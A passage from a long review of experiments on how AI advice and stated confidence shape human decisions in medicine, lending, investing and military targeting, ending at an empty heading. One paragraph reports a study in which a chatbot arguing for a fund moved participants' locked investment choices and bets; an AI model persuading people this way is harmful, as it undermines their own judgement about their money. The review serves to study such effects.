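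Parikh and colleagues counted a doctor's estimate as accurate if it fell within 33% of the figure from an established prognostic index, which they had updated with advice from specialists. Before doctors saw the forecast, 55% of their estimates were accurate. Seeing it raised that share by 21 percentage points on average. The gain was 27 points when the forecast gave a range in months, such as 18 to 24, and 33 points when it also compared the patient with the doctor's other patients. The comparison alone ("a poor prognosis") made no significant difference.

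The oncologists' decisions barely moved. Recommendations for advance care planning changed by 1.3 percentage points and for palliative care by 0.7.

"More accurate" here largely means "closer to the AI", because the researchers centred the algorithm's range on the same figure they used to score the answers. An oncologist who copied the range would have scored as accurate. But this makes the result useful for separating belief from action. The oncologists adopted the algorithm's estimate, or at least reported doing so, and it didn't affect what they recommended.

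The oncologists may have had good reasons not to change their decisions. A new belief should change a decision only if it crosses the treatment threshold, and guidelines already recommend both steps for patients like these. A doctor who would refer anyone with advanced lung cancer has no reason to change that decision after learning that the patient has 21 months to live rather than 30. The oncologists had also just answered the same question and may have wanted to be consistent. Because the forecasts were right, the unchanged decisions don't show that the oncologists would have resisted a wrong one.

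Both steps are also easy to reverse. A patient can stop seeing the palliative care team, and a conversation about future treatment does not commit anyone to a decision. The study therefore does not show that survival forecasts have no influence on doctors who are considering an irreversible action.

### Withdrawing life support

Withdrawing life support, such as mechanical ventilation, is a clear example of an irreversible medical decision because doctors expect the patient to die. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras et al., 2026), a review of 81 studies, describes it as a leading cause of death among patients with severe brain injuries. These patients usually can't speak for themselves, so their relatives decide with the doctors, often without a clear prognosis.

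A pessimistic forecast can cause the deaths it predicts. Suppose that 30 of 100 patients with similar injuries would survive if doctors kept treating them, but an AI puts each patient's chance of dying at 90% instead of 70%. Doctors believe it and withdraw treatment from 80 of the patients. All 80 die, including about 24 who would have survived with treatment. About six of the 20 who stay on treatment survive.

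The hospital's records show 94 deaths among 100 patients. Anyone who uses them to check the AI's calibration will conclude that its 90% estimate was slightly too optimistic, although it was 20 points too pessimistic. If engineers retrain the AI on those records, it will learn to state 94%. Researchers call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which doctors can also create without AI.

If surgeons operate on a lung for suspected cancer and the patient has only a scar, a pathologist discovers the mistake when examining the tissue. But when a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, nobody learns whether that patient would have woken up. To find the true survival rate, researchers need patients whose doctors kept treating them regardless of the forecast, for instance in hospitals where withdrawal is rare or in studies that hide the forecast from the treating team.

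Doctors' past decisions also affect what an AI can learn from medical records. Abboud and colleagues found that older patients were consistently more likely to have treatment withdrawn, independently of how severe their injuries were. In many of the studies they reviewed, the risk rose by 2–6% with each year of age. In one, age predicted early withdrawal more strongly than injury severity did. A model that learns to predict death from such records will give older patients a worse prognosis, partly because their brains recover less well and partly because doctors stopped treating such patients sooner. A doctor who reads "94% risk of death" can't tell how much of that figure reflects past decisions to stop treatment.

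Guidelines on coma after cardiac arrest generally tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours before predicting a poor outcome, and to rely on several tests that agree. Sedatives and cooling treatment can suppress the reflexes that doctors test, and some patients wake late, so a few more days provide a lot of new evidence. Waiting also breaks the loop described above, because a patient still on treatment on the fourth day has had a chance to prove the forecast wrong.

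An AI estimate could undermine this delay if it made the outcome seem settled on the first day. Doctors have much more left to learn about a patient when the estimated risk of death is 95% on day one than when it is 95% on day four, but the two estimates look identical on a screen. None of the clinician experiments described here tested whether an early, confident estimate leads doctors or families to withdraw treatment sooner.

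Waiting can also do harm. Treatment can prolong suffering, and some patients improve just enough to breathe unaided but remain severely disabled. If the patient would not have wanted such a life, the family may no longer be able to refuse it simply by stopping the ventilator. Doctors therefore sometimes agree on a time-limited trial, in which they continue treatment for a fixed period and then decide again.

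Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, built a system to help doctors decide whether to continue or withdraw intensive care treatment. They asked 36 intensive care doctors at two Amsterdam hospitals to judge 25 hypothetical patients each, choosing whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. They then fitted a statistical model to these choices, using 12 factors such as age, frailty, expected disability and the wishes of the patient or family. A doctor who enters these details for a new patient sees the estimated percentage of colleagues who would make each choice. In the published example, the estimate for continuing treatment was 9%.

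That percentage measures agreement among doctors and not the patient's chance of recovery, as the model's published weights make clear. Take a somewhat frail 70-year-old who isn't improving, and whom doctors expect to be left with mild heart problems and moderate lung and neurological disability. If nothing else changes except the patient's or family's view of future physical disability, the model gives roughly these predictions:

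| View of future disability | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly acceptable | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Most likely unacceptable | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The medical outlook is the same in both rows. A tired doctor could easily misread "13% continue" as a 13% chance of survival, or "55% withdraw" as a 55% chance that withdrawal is right. The system also relies on the doctor's forecast of how disabled the patient will be. If that forecast is too pessimistic, the percentages will shift towards withdrawal and may seem to confirm the forecast.

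Thoral and colleagues built the system to make the reasons for a decision explicit. It colours each factor by how strongly it counts for or against continuing treatment. They developed it from doctors' choices but did not test how using it affects their decisions. It might show a doctor who is about to withdraw treatment that most colleagues would try another week. It might also discourage a doctor from continuing when 91% of colleagues would not do so unconditionally, because if the patient then suffered for weeks and died, the doctor would have to justify having disagreed with almost all of them.

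## Experiments with lenders and investors

Lenders, like doctors who withdraw life support, have trouble learning from some of their mistakes. They find out whether the people they lend to repay, but not whether the applicants they turned down would have. Researchers can look up whether past approved loans were repaid, so they can use those applications to test how lenders respond to an AI's confidence.

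### Which financial choices are hard to undo

A bank that regrets a loan can sometimes sell it to another lender, but a buyer who suspects the borrower is in trouble will pay much less than the borrower owes. Someone who regrets buying a house or a share of a private company may need months to sell it, and will pay fees. A worker who gives up a guaranteed pension for a cash sum usually can't buy it back.

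Moving savings between ordinary investment funds is much easier to reverse, and most experiments on AI investment advice involve choices of this kind. However, switching back does not recover money the investor has already lost.

### Exact scores and yes-or-no signals

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience to judge real past applications to the lender Home Credit. The specialists saw details such as each applicant's income, age, time in their current job and credit scores. They estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time, then approved or refused the loan. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

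Every specialist made ten decisions in each of five formats, in random order. In one format they had no AI. In another they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the other three they learned only whether that estimate was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

| What specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Exact score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
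| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Specialists did best with a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff at 50, although it gave them less information than the exact score. They would have been right 66% of the time by approving everyone, and 82% by always following the AI. The signal's advantage over the exact score shrank from 4 percentage points to 3 after adjustment for differences between applications. Among only the specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, about two-thirds of the total, this advantage could have been due to chance.

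Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a cut-off of 50% would work best. Their theory puts the cut-off at the score where someone who knew nothing else about the applicant would be indifferent between approving and refusing. The formula is the same as for the treatment threshold, H/(H + B), where H is now the loss on a bad loan and B the gain on a good one. Right and wrong decisions counted equally in the experiment, so the cut-off was 50%. A lender who earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $4,000 on a bad one should set it at 80%.

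The theory shows that this cut-off is close to the best one if a small change in the cut-off has little effect on who follows the signal, and if the cases in which people follow the signal are fairly typical of all cases.

### Why less detail helped

Hiding detail could help these specialists because they gave the AI's score too little weight compared with their own reading of the application. It can't help a person who weighs all the evidence correctly.

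Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and makes a final estimate by weighting that view at 60% and the AI's score at 40%. An AI score of 55 brings the estimate to 46%, so the specialist refuses the loan. If the specialist instead learns only that the score is above 50, and knows that such scores average 80, the estimate rises to 56% and the specialist approves the loan. An applicant with a score of 95 would get the loan either way.

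The results fit this explanation. When the AI's score was between 34 and 66, specialists were right 66% of the time with the yes-or-no signal at 50, 61% without AI and 58% with the exact score. Good applicants they turned down made up 26% of the applications in that range with the exact score and 20% without AI. Specialists may have taken a middling score such as 55 as a warning, even though it was high enough to justify approval under the payment rule.

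The specialists treated a "yes" at least partly as evidence. They approved more of the applications marked "yes" when the cut-off was 70 than when it was 30, which was right because a score above 70 is stronger evidence. Most of them also approved applications when their own estimate was above 50% and refused them when it was below, so their mistakes came mainly from their beliefs about applicants rather than a badly chosen decision threshold. This comparison of estimates and decisions combined all the formats, so it could have missed a small shift in the threshold with one of them.

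The yes-or-no signal did lead to more lending. The next table shows what happened per 100 applications. It leaves out about a fifth of the decisions made with AI, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| | Loans approved | Approved but not repaid on time | Good applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64 | 15 | 17 |
| Exact score | 66 | 15 | 15 |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 69 | 13 | 12 |

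Specialists approved more loans overall with the yes-or-no signal, but fewer bad ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity was about 0.8 without AI, 0.9 with the exact score and 1.2 with the yes-or-no signal, while the criterion fell only slightly. AI made these professionals more willing to take a step that is hard to reverse, mostly because it helped them tell good loans from bad.

Coarse signals are not always better. The AI had all the information the specialists had, so they would have done best by following it every time, and any format that made them follow it more would have helped. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no benefit from coarser signals in their fact-checking experiment. People in that experiment could search the web for their own evidence.

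With a single cut-off, a lender also can't tell a score of 82 from one of 98. Suppose the lender who stands to lose $4,000 could spend $100 to check the applicant's finances. Approving without the check is then worthwhile only above 97.5%, the same figure as for the surgeon who could order a biopsy. A lender who followed a "yes" given at 80% would approve many loans that should have been checked first. Automated systems at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the US mortgage companies, avoid this by using categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". The specialists in the experiment had no category equivalent to "Refer".

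### When lenders know something the algorithm doesn't

Showing lenders the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation seems to help them decide when to overrule it. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see these reasons. According to Lu in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), those who saw them didn't overrule the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, especially when the reasons seemed to contradict each other. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Lu also warned that frequent disagreement made decisions worse, but gave no figures for any of these effects.

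Loan officers may also have information the algorithm lacks, such as an impression of how well an owner runs a shop. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its officers added more profit over the AI's recommendations alone when they gathered more of this "soft" information, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. The evidence comes from company records, so other differences between loans or officers could explain part of these results.

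### How far AI advice changes the risk investors take

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much investment risk people took after seeing AI advice. The researchers asked 400 South Korean workers to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 products. The workers then saw one of two AI-written portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. One AI portfolio was cautious and the other was aggressive, with 30% in a single "very high risk" product. A simulation of each worker's final portfolio determined a bonus of up to 30,000 won, a little over $20.

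About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive recommendation put about 14 percentage points more of their balance into high-risk products, or nearly $14,000 of a $100,000 pension. An investor with that pension could move the money back the next day, but would have lost about $4,100 if those products fell by 30% first. That group's expected returns were also 1.2 percentage points a year higher, and the trade-off between risk and return was no better or worse.

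Four-fifths of people changed their portfolio, and on average they made about half the change that the AI recommended. Of all 400 participants, 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both higher returns and lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved less towards the AI's recommendation.

The recommendations looked more certain than they were. Choi and colleagues had given each model the same request 100 times and used its most common answer. The aggressive portfolio came up 32 times and the cautious one 16 times, but participants saw a single set of exact percentages. Showing participants how much the answers varied would have given them a rough confidence estimate and might have changed how much risk they took.

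Adding a short rationale made no clear difference. With a rationale, 41% of the gap between the recommendations carried over into final portfolios, compared with 32% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026) found something similar among real clients of a French robo-adviser, an automated investment service. Charts explaining why the service recommended a certain level of risk didn't produce the expected increase in acceptance.

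Assurances about software quality also had little effect in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025). People entrusted similar sums to an AI adviser whatever its level of quality assurance, and somewhat more to a human adviser. Like a track record, these assurances described the system as a whole.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports on a Harvard Business Review experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident than those who talked to colleagues, and made less accurate forecasts. The participants didn't trade, so the experiment doesn't show how much money they would have risked.

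### A human name on the advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, gave customers of a large German savings bank money to invest in personal loans. Investing in a loan is closer to a lasting commitment than choosing a fund, because the investor normally has to wait for the borrower to repay. Customers made a first decision, received advice and then decided again. They followed the advice more closely when told it came from a banker and an AI together than when it came from an AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier loans.

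The two kinds of advice were equally good on average. A follow-up online experiment found no evidence that people preferred the joint advice because they thought it was more accurate. Yang and colleagues conclude that a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the advice. If so, reassurance can make investors more willing to follow advice without making them think it is more likely to be right, as would happen if their decision threshold fell. But the researchers measured agreement with the advice, which could also be advice not to invest.

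Results from other experiments are mixed on whether people prefer human advisers. In a study described in the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans preferred human expertise for stock market forecasts. But in an experiment on savings plans at the University of Bayreuth (2026), AI advice influenced people's choices more than human advice did, whether the advice was good or bad. Among people investing smaller amounts, about 28% chose the better provider without advice, compared with more than 74% with good AI advice.

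### Losing faith after a loss

Algorithm aversion could be a particular problem in investing because good advice often loses money. Suppose an AI correctly gives a fund a 60% chance of beating a savings account each year. If the years are independent, the fund has a 78% chance of falling behind at least once in three years. An investor who abandons the AI at that point, as people in the forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues might have done, would be reacting to a result that the AI's estimate implied was likely. An investor who loses faith in the AI and sells after a fall also misses any recovery, which can do lasting damage.

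Evidence is mixed on whether investors rely less on AI advice when it performs poorly. Mahmud, Islam and Krishnan (2025), in *Human-Robo-advisor collaboration in decision-making*, found in an experiment with 334 people that reliance on robo-advisers depended on information about their performance and on whether the advice was framed in terms of gains or losses. But Tse, Hanaki and Mao, in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, found that people forecasting share prices relied about equally on good and poor algorithms, though people with more experience of the task relied on them less. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts*, found that participants were willing to pay more for an algorithm's share price forecasts than for financial experts' forecasts. None of these experiments followed investors who had lost a substantial part of their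 own savings on an AI's advice.

### Small stakes and large commitments

Apart from the loan specialists' scores, none of these experiments varied the AI's apparent confidence while keeping its advice the same. *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, a trial registered in the AEA RCT Registry, comes close. It compares an AI described as accurate in 80 of 100 cases with one described as accurate in 65 to 95 of 100, but its participants estimate the calories in photographs of meals rather than lend or invest.

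*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that made a financial choice final. Participants in Britain, the US and India divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They either chatted with an AI that argued for one of the funds or read cards that favoured one, then divided the money again. After saving this choice, they learned that they could no longer change it. They could then keep a small bonus, $1 for the Americans, or stake some of it on their locked strategy, with a chance of doubling it and a risk of losing half.

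People who had chatted with the AI were more likely to switch to the fund it favoured and more likely to stake some of their bonus. Participants didn't know their choice was final when they made it, so the experiment can't show whether finality made them more careful. The researchers also offered participants a meeting with a professional adviser to apply the strategy to their own finances, but the AI chat didn't significantly increase the number who accepted. Their greater willingness to risk part of a dollar therefore didn't clearly extend to their savings.

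## Experiments with soldiers and intelligence officials

Someone who approves a raid or an air strike often knows the target only from intelligence reports. Intelligence agencies were arguing about how to express uncertainty in those reports long before they used AI, and researchers have since tested how officials respond to different ways of expressing it. In some of these tests, officials rated their support both for acting and for waiting. Few experiments on AI advice have collected both ratings.

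### How intelligence analysts express doubt

US intelligence analysts usually describe likelihood with a fixed set of "estimative words", such as "even chance", "likely" and "very likely". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) gives some of the official reasons for avoiding numbers. According to a 2007 intelligence estimate, precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages. The phrases still stand for ranges of probability. Under the Director of National Intelligence's standards, "very likely" can mean a probability as low as 80%.

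A reader who doesn't know the official ranges for probability terms may take them to mean something else. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood lists of terms based on evidence of how people interpret them better than the lists US and British intelligence used at the time.

Analysts also give many judgements a separate "confidence level", such as low or high, which describes how solid the basis for the judgement is. Unlike an AI system's confidence estimate, it does not describe how likely the judgement is to be right, so an analyst can be nearly certain of something and still report it with low confidence.

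In 2007, analysts concluded that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, recalls telling President George W. Bush that it was of course part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the other parts of such a programme, so Hayden gave the judgement only low confidence. Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

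*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) argues that the word "confidence" mixes up three things: how much reliable evidence supports an estimate, how far reasonable analysts disagree about it, and how much it might change with further investigation. For example, during the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When officials first told President Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to look for more evidence. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to find any, and the people inside might leave or discover that they were being watched. Nobody had confirmed who lived there, but there was little to gain by waiting, and Obama approved the raid.

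### Numbers instead of words

Many officials worry that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers at or just below the rank of colonel, and with members of the public. Participants read about imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. Some saw the analysts' estimates in words, such as "likely" or "very likely", and others saw the equivalent percentages, 65% and 80%. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

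If the numbers had any effect, they made people more cautious. Among 1,458 members of the public, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with percentages than with words. One group of 199 officials considered only the hostage rescue, and were told either that the hostages were "likely" to be there or that the chance was 65%. Their support for acting was 5.33 with the word and 4.52 with the number, while their support for waiting was 3.14 and 4.11. The other 208 officials considered three decisions. Their support for the same version of the rescue was 0.92 points lower with the number, but the difference across all three decisions was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance.

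This seems to count against the idea that precise figures lower the decision threshold, but the numbers may have made participants more cautious by changing their beliefs. Friedman and colleagues took each percentage from the middle of the official range for the word. An official who reads "likely" as about 75% will think the hostages less likely to be there after seeing 65%, and may stop supporting the raid for that reason alone. Among the public, the numbers had the largest effect in the cases with middling probabilities, where a small change in belief is most likely to change the decision. Participants didn't say what probability they had in mind, so the experiment can't show whether the numbers changed their beliefs, their threshold or both.

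Numbers had a drawback when officials made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, people judged the chances that statements about world affairs were true, such as a claim about whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from the list of words, especially if they were poor at the task. One possible reason is that someone who is nearly sure may write 95%, while the nearest phrase, "very likely", covers a range that starts at 80%.

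*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. An imperfectly calibrated AI could therefore still be better calibrated than the people whose estimates it replaces.

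### Telling officials what could still change

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their three kinds of confidence on 223 officials at the National War College in Washington. In the hostage case, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in the compound at 60% or 75%. They also said whether they had little or plenty of reliable evidence, whether they disagreed significantly, and whether further investigation could substantially change their estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each of these separately, and each had its own effect on how the officials evaluated the decisions.

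As with the surgeon's 85%, a 75% chance that the hostages are there can justify either a raid now or another day of surveillance, depending on what more the analysts could learn. An AI score of 0.75 doesn't include that information, but the experiment suggests that officials would use it if they had it. The advice in this experiment and the previous one came from fictional human analysts, so officials might respond differently to the same words from an AI.

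### Identifying aircraft with an AI or a human analyst

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared advice from AI and people in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

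People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The pattern is weak evidence about AI experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Participants were also more likely to switch when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training.

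In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. After five practice rounds with feedback, everyone tried to identify ten aircraft from the shape of the wings and tail. In the first five, which were easier, people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

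The researchers used "high confidence" and "low confidence" to describe an adviser's preparation. Participants read that a high-confidence adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions", and that a low-confidence one was still being tested and trained.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the adviser was "high confidence" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
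| Switched when the adviser was "low confidence" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier aircraft, estimated) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made hardly any difference to civilians. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was an AI. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact figures.

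Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, since a well-tested system deserves more trust. It usually does, but in this experiment the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate, because the researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right. The description also resembled a track record more than a confidence estimate, since it applied equally to every aircraft. The result shows that assurances about a system can make future officers more willing to change an identification, even when the assurances are uninformative.

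The cadets were better than the civilians at resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may be the reason, but the groups' different skill levels and test dates could also explain it. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still resisted wrong advice better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when most people had less experience with AI.

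Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier trials with an AI, and treat this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half of those trials, so people must have kept their first answer in about 90% of the trials where it was right. In many of these, especially among the cadets, their first answer was presumably already right, so they had nothing to change.

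### Approving strikes on AI intelligence

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and his co-authors Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to decide whether to fire, a step beyond identifying an aircraft. They ran two experiments using a close replica they had built of an AI system used in military targeting.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. The researchers found no sign of automation bias, although critics of Lavender, a system Israel has used in Gaza, had accused officers of approving its targets with little thought.

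Shereshevsky attributes the result to algorithm aversion, which is thought to be stronger when the stakes are high. But the gap could be larger in cases with more civilian harm even if people distrust AI equally in every case. Suppose an officer thinks a target is 90% likely to be genuine if a human analyst found it and 80% likely if the AI did. If the officer needs to be 60% sure to approve a strike in an empty field, they would approve both targets. If they need to be 85% sure to approve one beside an apartment block, they would approve only the analyst's target. The same distrust of the AI changes only the second decision, where the threshold is higher.

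It is also unclear whether the officer is wrong to distrust the AI. Preferring a human source is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable, and approval rates alone don't measure reliability. They also don't rule out automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. If officers would approve 20% of mistaken targets with neither source, 50% with the AI's backing, and 60% with a human analyst's, they prefer the human analyst but still rely too much on the AI.

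Giving participants more detail about the target removed the gap between AI and human intelligence. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), this reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the AI's recommendations.

The details may have improved people's judgement, or they may just have made strikes easier to approve. Suppose an AI recommends 100 strikes, 80 on genuine targets and 20 by mistake, and officers given no details approve half of each, including 10 mistaken strikes. If details raise approval of both kinds to 65%, officers approve 13 mistaken strikes. If details instead help officers spot errors, they might approve 62 genuine targets and only three mistaken ones. Officers approve 65 strikes in either case, which could bring the AI level with the human analysts.

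Testing whether supporting details improve soldiers' judgement or only make them more willing to accept an AI's recommendation requires cases in which the details contradict the recommendation, such as a supposed weapons store where the data show families coming and going. Explanations often made members of the public accept an AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones, so we can't assume that details improve soldiers' judgement. Soldiers may do better than the public if they have learned to recognise good intelligence.

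The experiments varied the source of the intelligence and the amount of detail, but not the AI's apparent confidence, so they don't show whether participants would have approved a target marked "95% match" more often than one marked "70% match". Shereshevsky also cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

### Random advice about whether to fire

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Civilians controlled an armed drone in a simulation. They saw eight photographs, each shown for less than a second with a symbol marking it as an ally or an enemy. One photograph then reappeared without the symbol, and they had to remember whether it was an ally or an enemy and choose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

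A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, with remarks such as "I don't agree. I think this image had an ally symbol." According to UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news release from Holbrook's university, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final ones about 50%. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their answer and became significantly more confident in it.

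The participants knew the robot could be wrong. The researchers had also shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the task as real. Making the robot look human had only a small effect, since people also deferred to box-like robots about two-thirds of the time.

Some of this deference could have been reasonable for participants. The symbol had disappeared from the photograph, so they could check their memory only against the robot's answer. A person who is right 70% of the time, and who believes the robot is right 80% of the time, should conclude after a disagreement that the robot has a 63% chance of being right. The mistake was to believe that the robot was accurate, and participants couldn't discover it because nobody told them whether their answers were correct.

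63% confidence is a poor reason to kill someone identified as an enemy, but a much better reason to call off a strike, because withdrawing from a real enemy usually leaves a chance to fire later. The two-thirds figure combines people who changed from "ally" to "enemy" with people who changed the other way, so it shows that they were willing to follow the robot, but not that the robot made them more willing to kill.

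Participants had two chances to confirm or change their choice, and in between the robot made comments such as "I hope you are right" or "Thank you for changing your mind," so some people may have given way to social pressure. The experiment did not include a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive.

### Labels that made no detectable difference

AI advice had no detectable effect in an experiment funded by the Australian Army. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 test of 81 trainee officers. The trainees watched 12 short video clips and used a mouse to aim a remote weapon that protected friendly troops. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainees had orders to fire only if they positively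 identified hostile intent.

Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated the output of image-recognition software. Neither accurate nor inaccurate labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the correct decision, compared with clips without labels.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. But the trainees often misjudged what they saw. For the clearer footage in one set of clips, the published estimates imply that they made the right decision about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. Even correct labels didn't measurably improve the trainees' decisions.

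The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Where trainees were right about half the time, the results are consistent with correct labels raising or lowering that rate by around 10 percentage points. The labels also identified objects rather than recommending whether to shoot. Judging by the Kentucky bail hearings, a box marked "engage" might have had more influence than one marked "rifle".

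### Why the results differ

The four experiments that tested how people use AI advice on targets differed in several ways that could explain their results.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young civilians | Yes, for the easier aircraft | AI or human analyst | Cadets followed 8% of wrong AI advice, civilians 18% |
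| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Partly, when given more detail | AI or human intelligence | Fewer strikes approved with AI |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | No | Robot agreed or disagreed | About two-thirds of disagreements changed the answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | Yes, by watching the video | Labels or no labels | No detectable effect |

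The chance to check the advice probably matters most. Holbrook's participants could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory. The Australian trainees could watch the stranger themselves, and Kahn's participants could compare most of the easier aircraft with a guide. Horowitz and Kahn also found that the difficulty of the task affected people's response to advice. A commander who approves a strike from a headquarters may be more like Holbrook's participants, because the commander sees a summary and must take much of it on trust.

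Military training could also explain part of the difference. The only direct comparison, between West Point cadets and civilians, is consistent with this. But all the cadets and trainees were at the start of their careers, and probably few had faced a decision to kill. Their views of AI may also poorly predict what they would do under pressure. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, people who had a robot adviser often questioned its moral authority, and none described following it blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them, and Holbrook's participants had also taken their task seriously.

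Holbrook and colleagues measured whether advice changed people's minds, while *Black Box Warfare* measured whether people preferred one source to another. Someone could reverse a decision on a robot's advice and still be more willing to reverse it on a human colleague's. The results may therefore conflict less than the terms "overtrust" and "algorithm aversion" imply.

Experiments on single decisions also don't capture how AI can increase the number of decisions. Shereshevsky regards this as the deeper danger, though his argument is theoretical and doesn't rest on his experiments. International law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to attack every one, and in the past they often attacked only some because they couldn't find or strike them all. In his illustration, human analysts might identify 100 legitimate targets a year, while an AI could identify 50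 a day. An officer who distrusted the AI and rejected half its targets would still approve more than 9,000 strikes a year, compared with 100 for an officer who approved every target the human analysts found.

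## Incidents and records of real use

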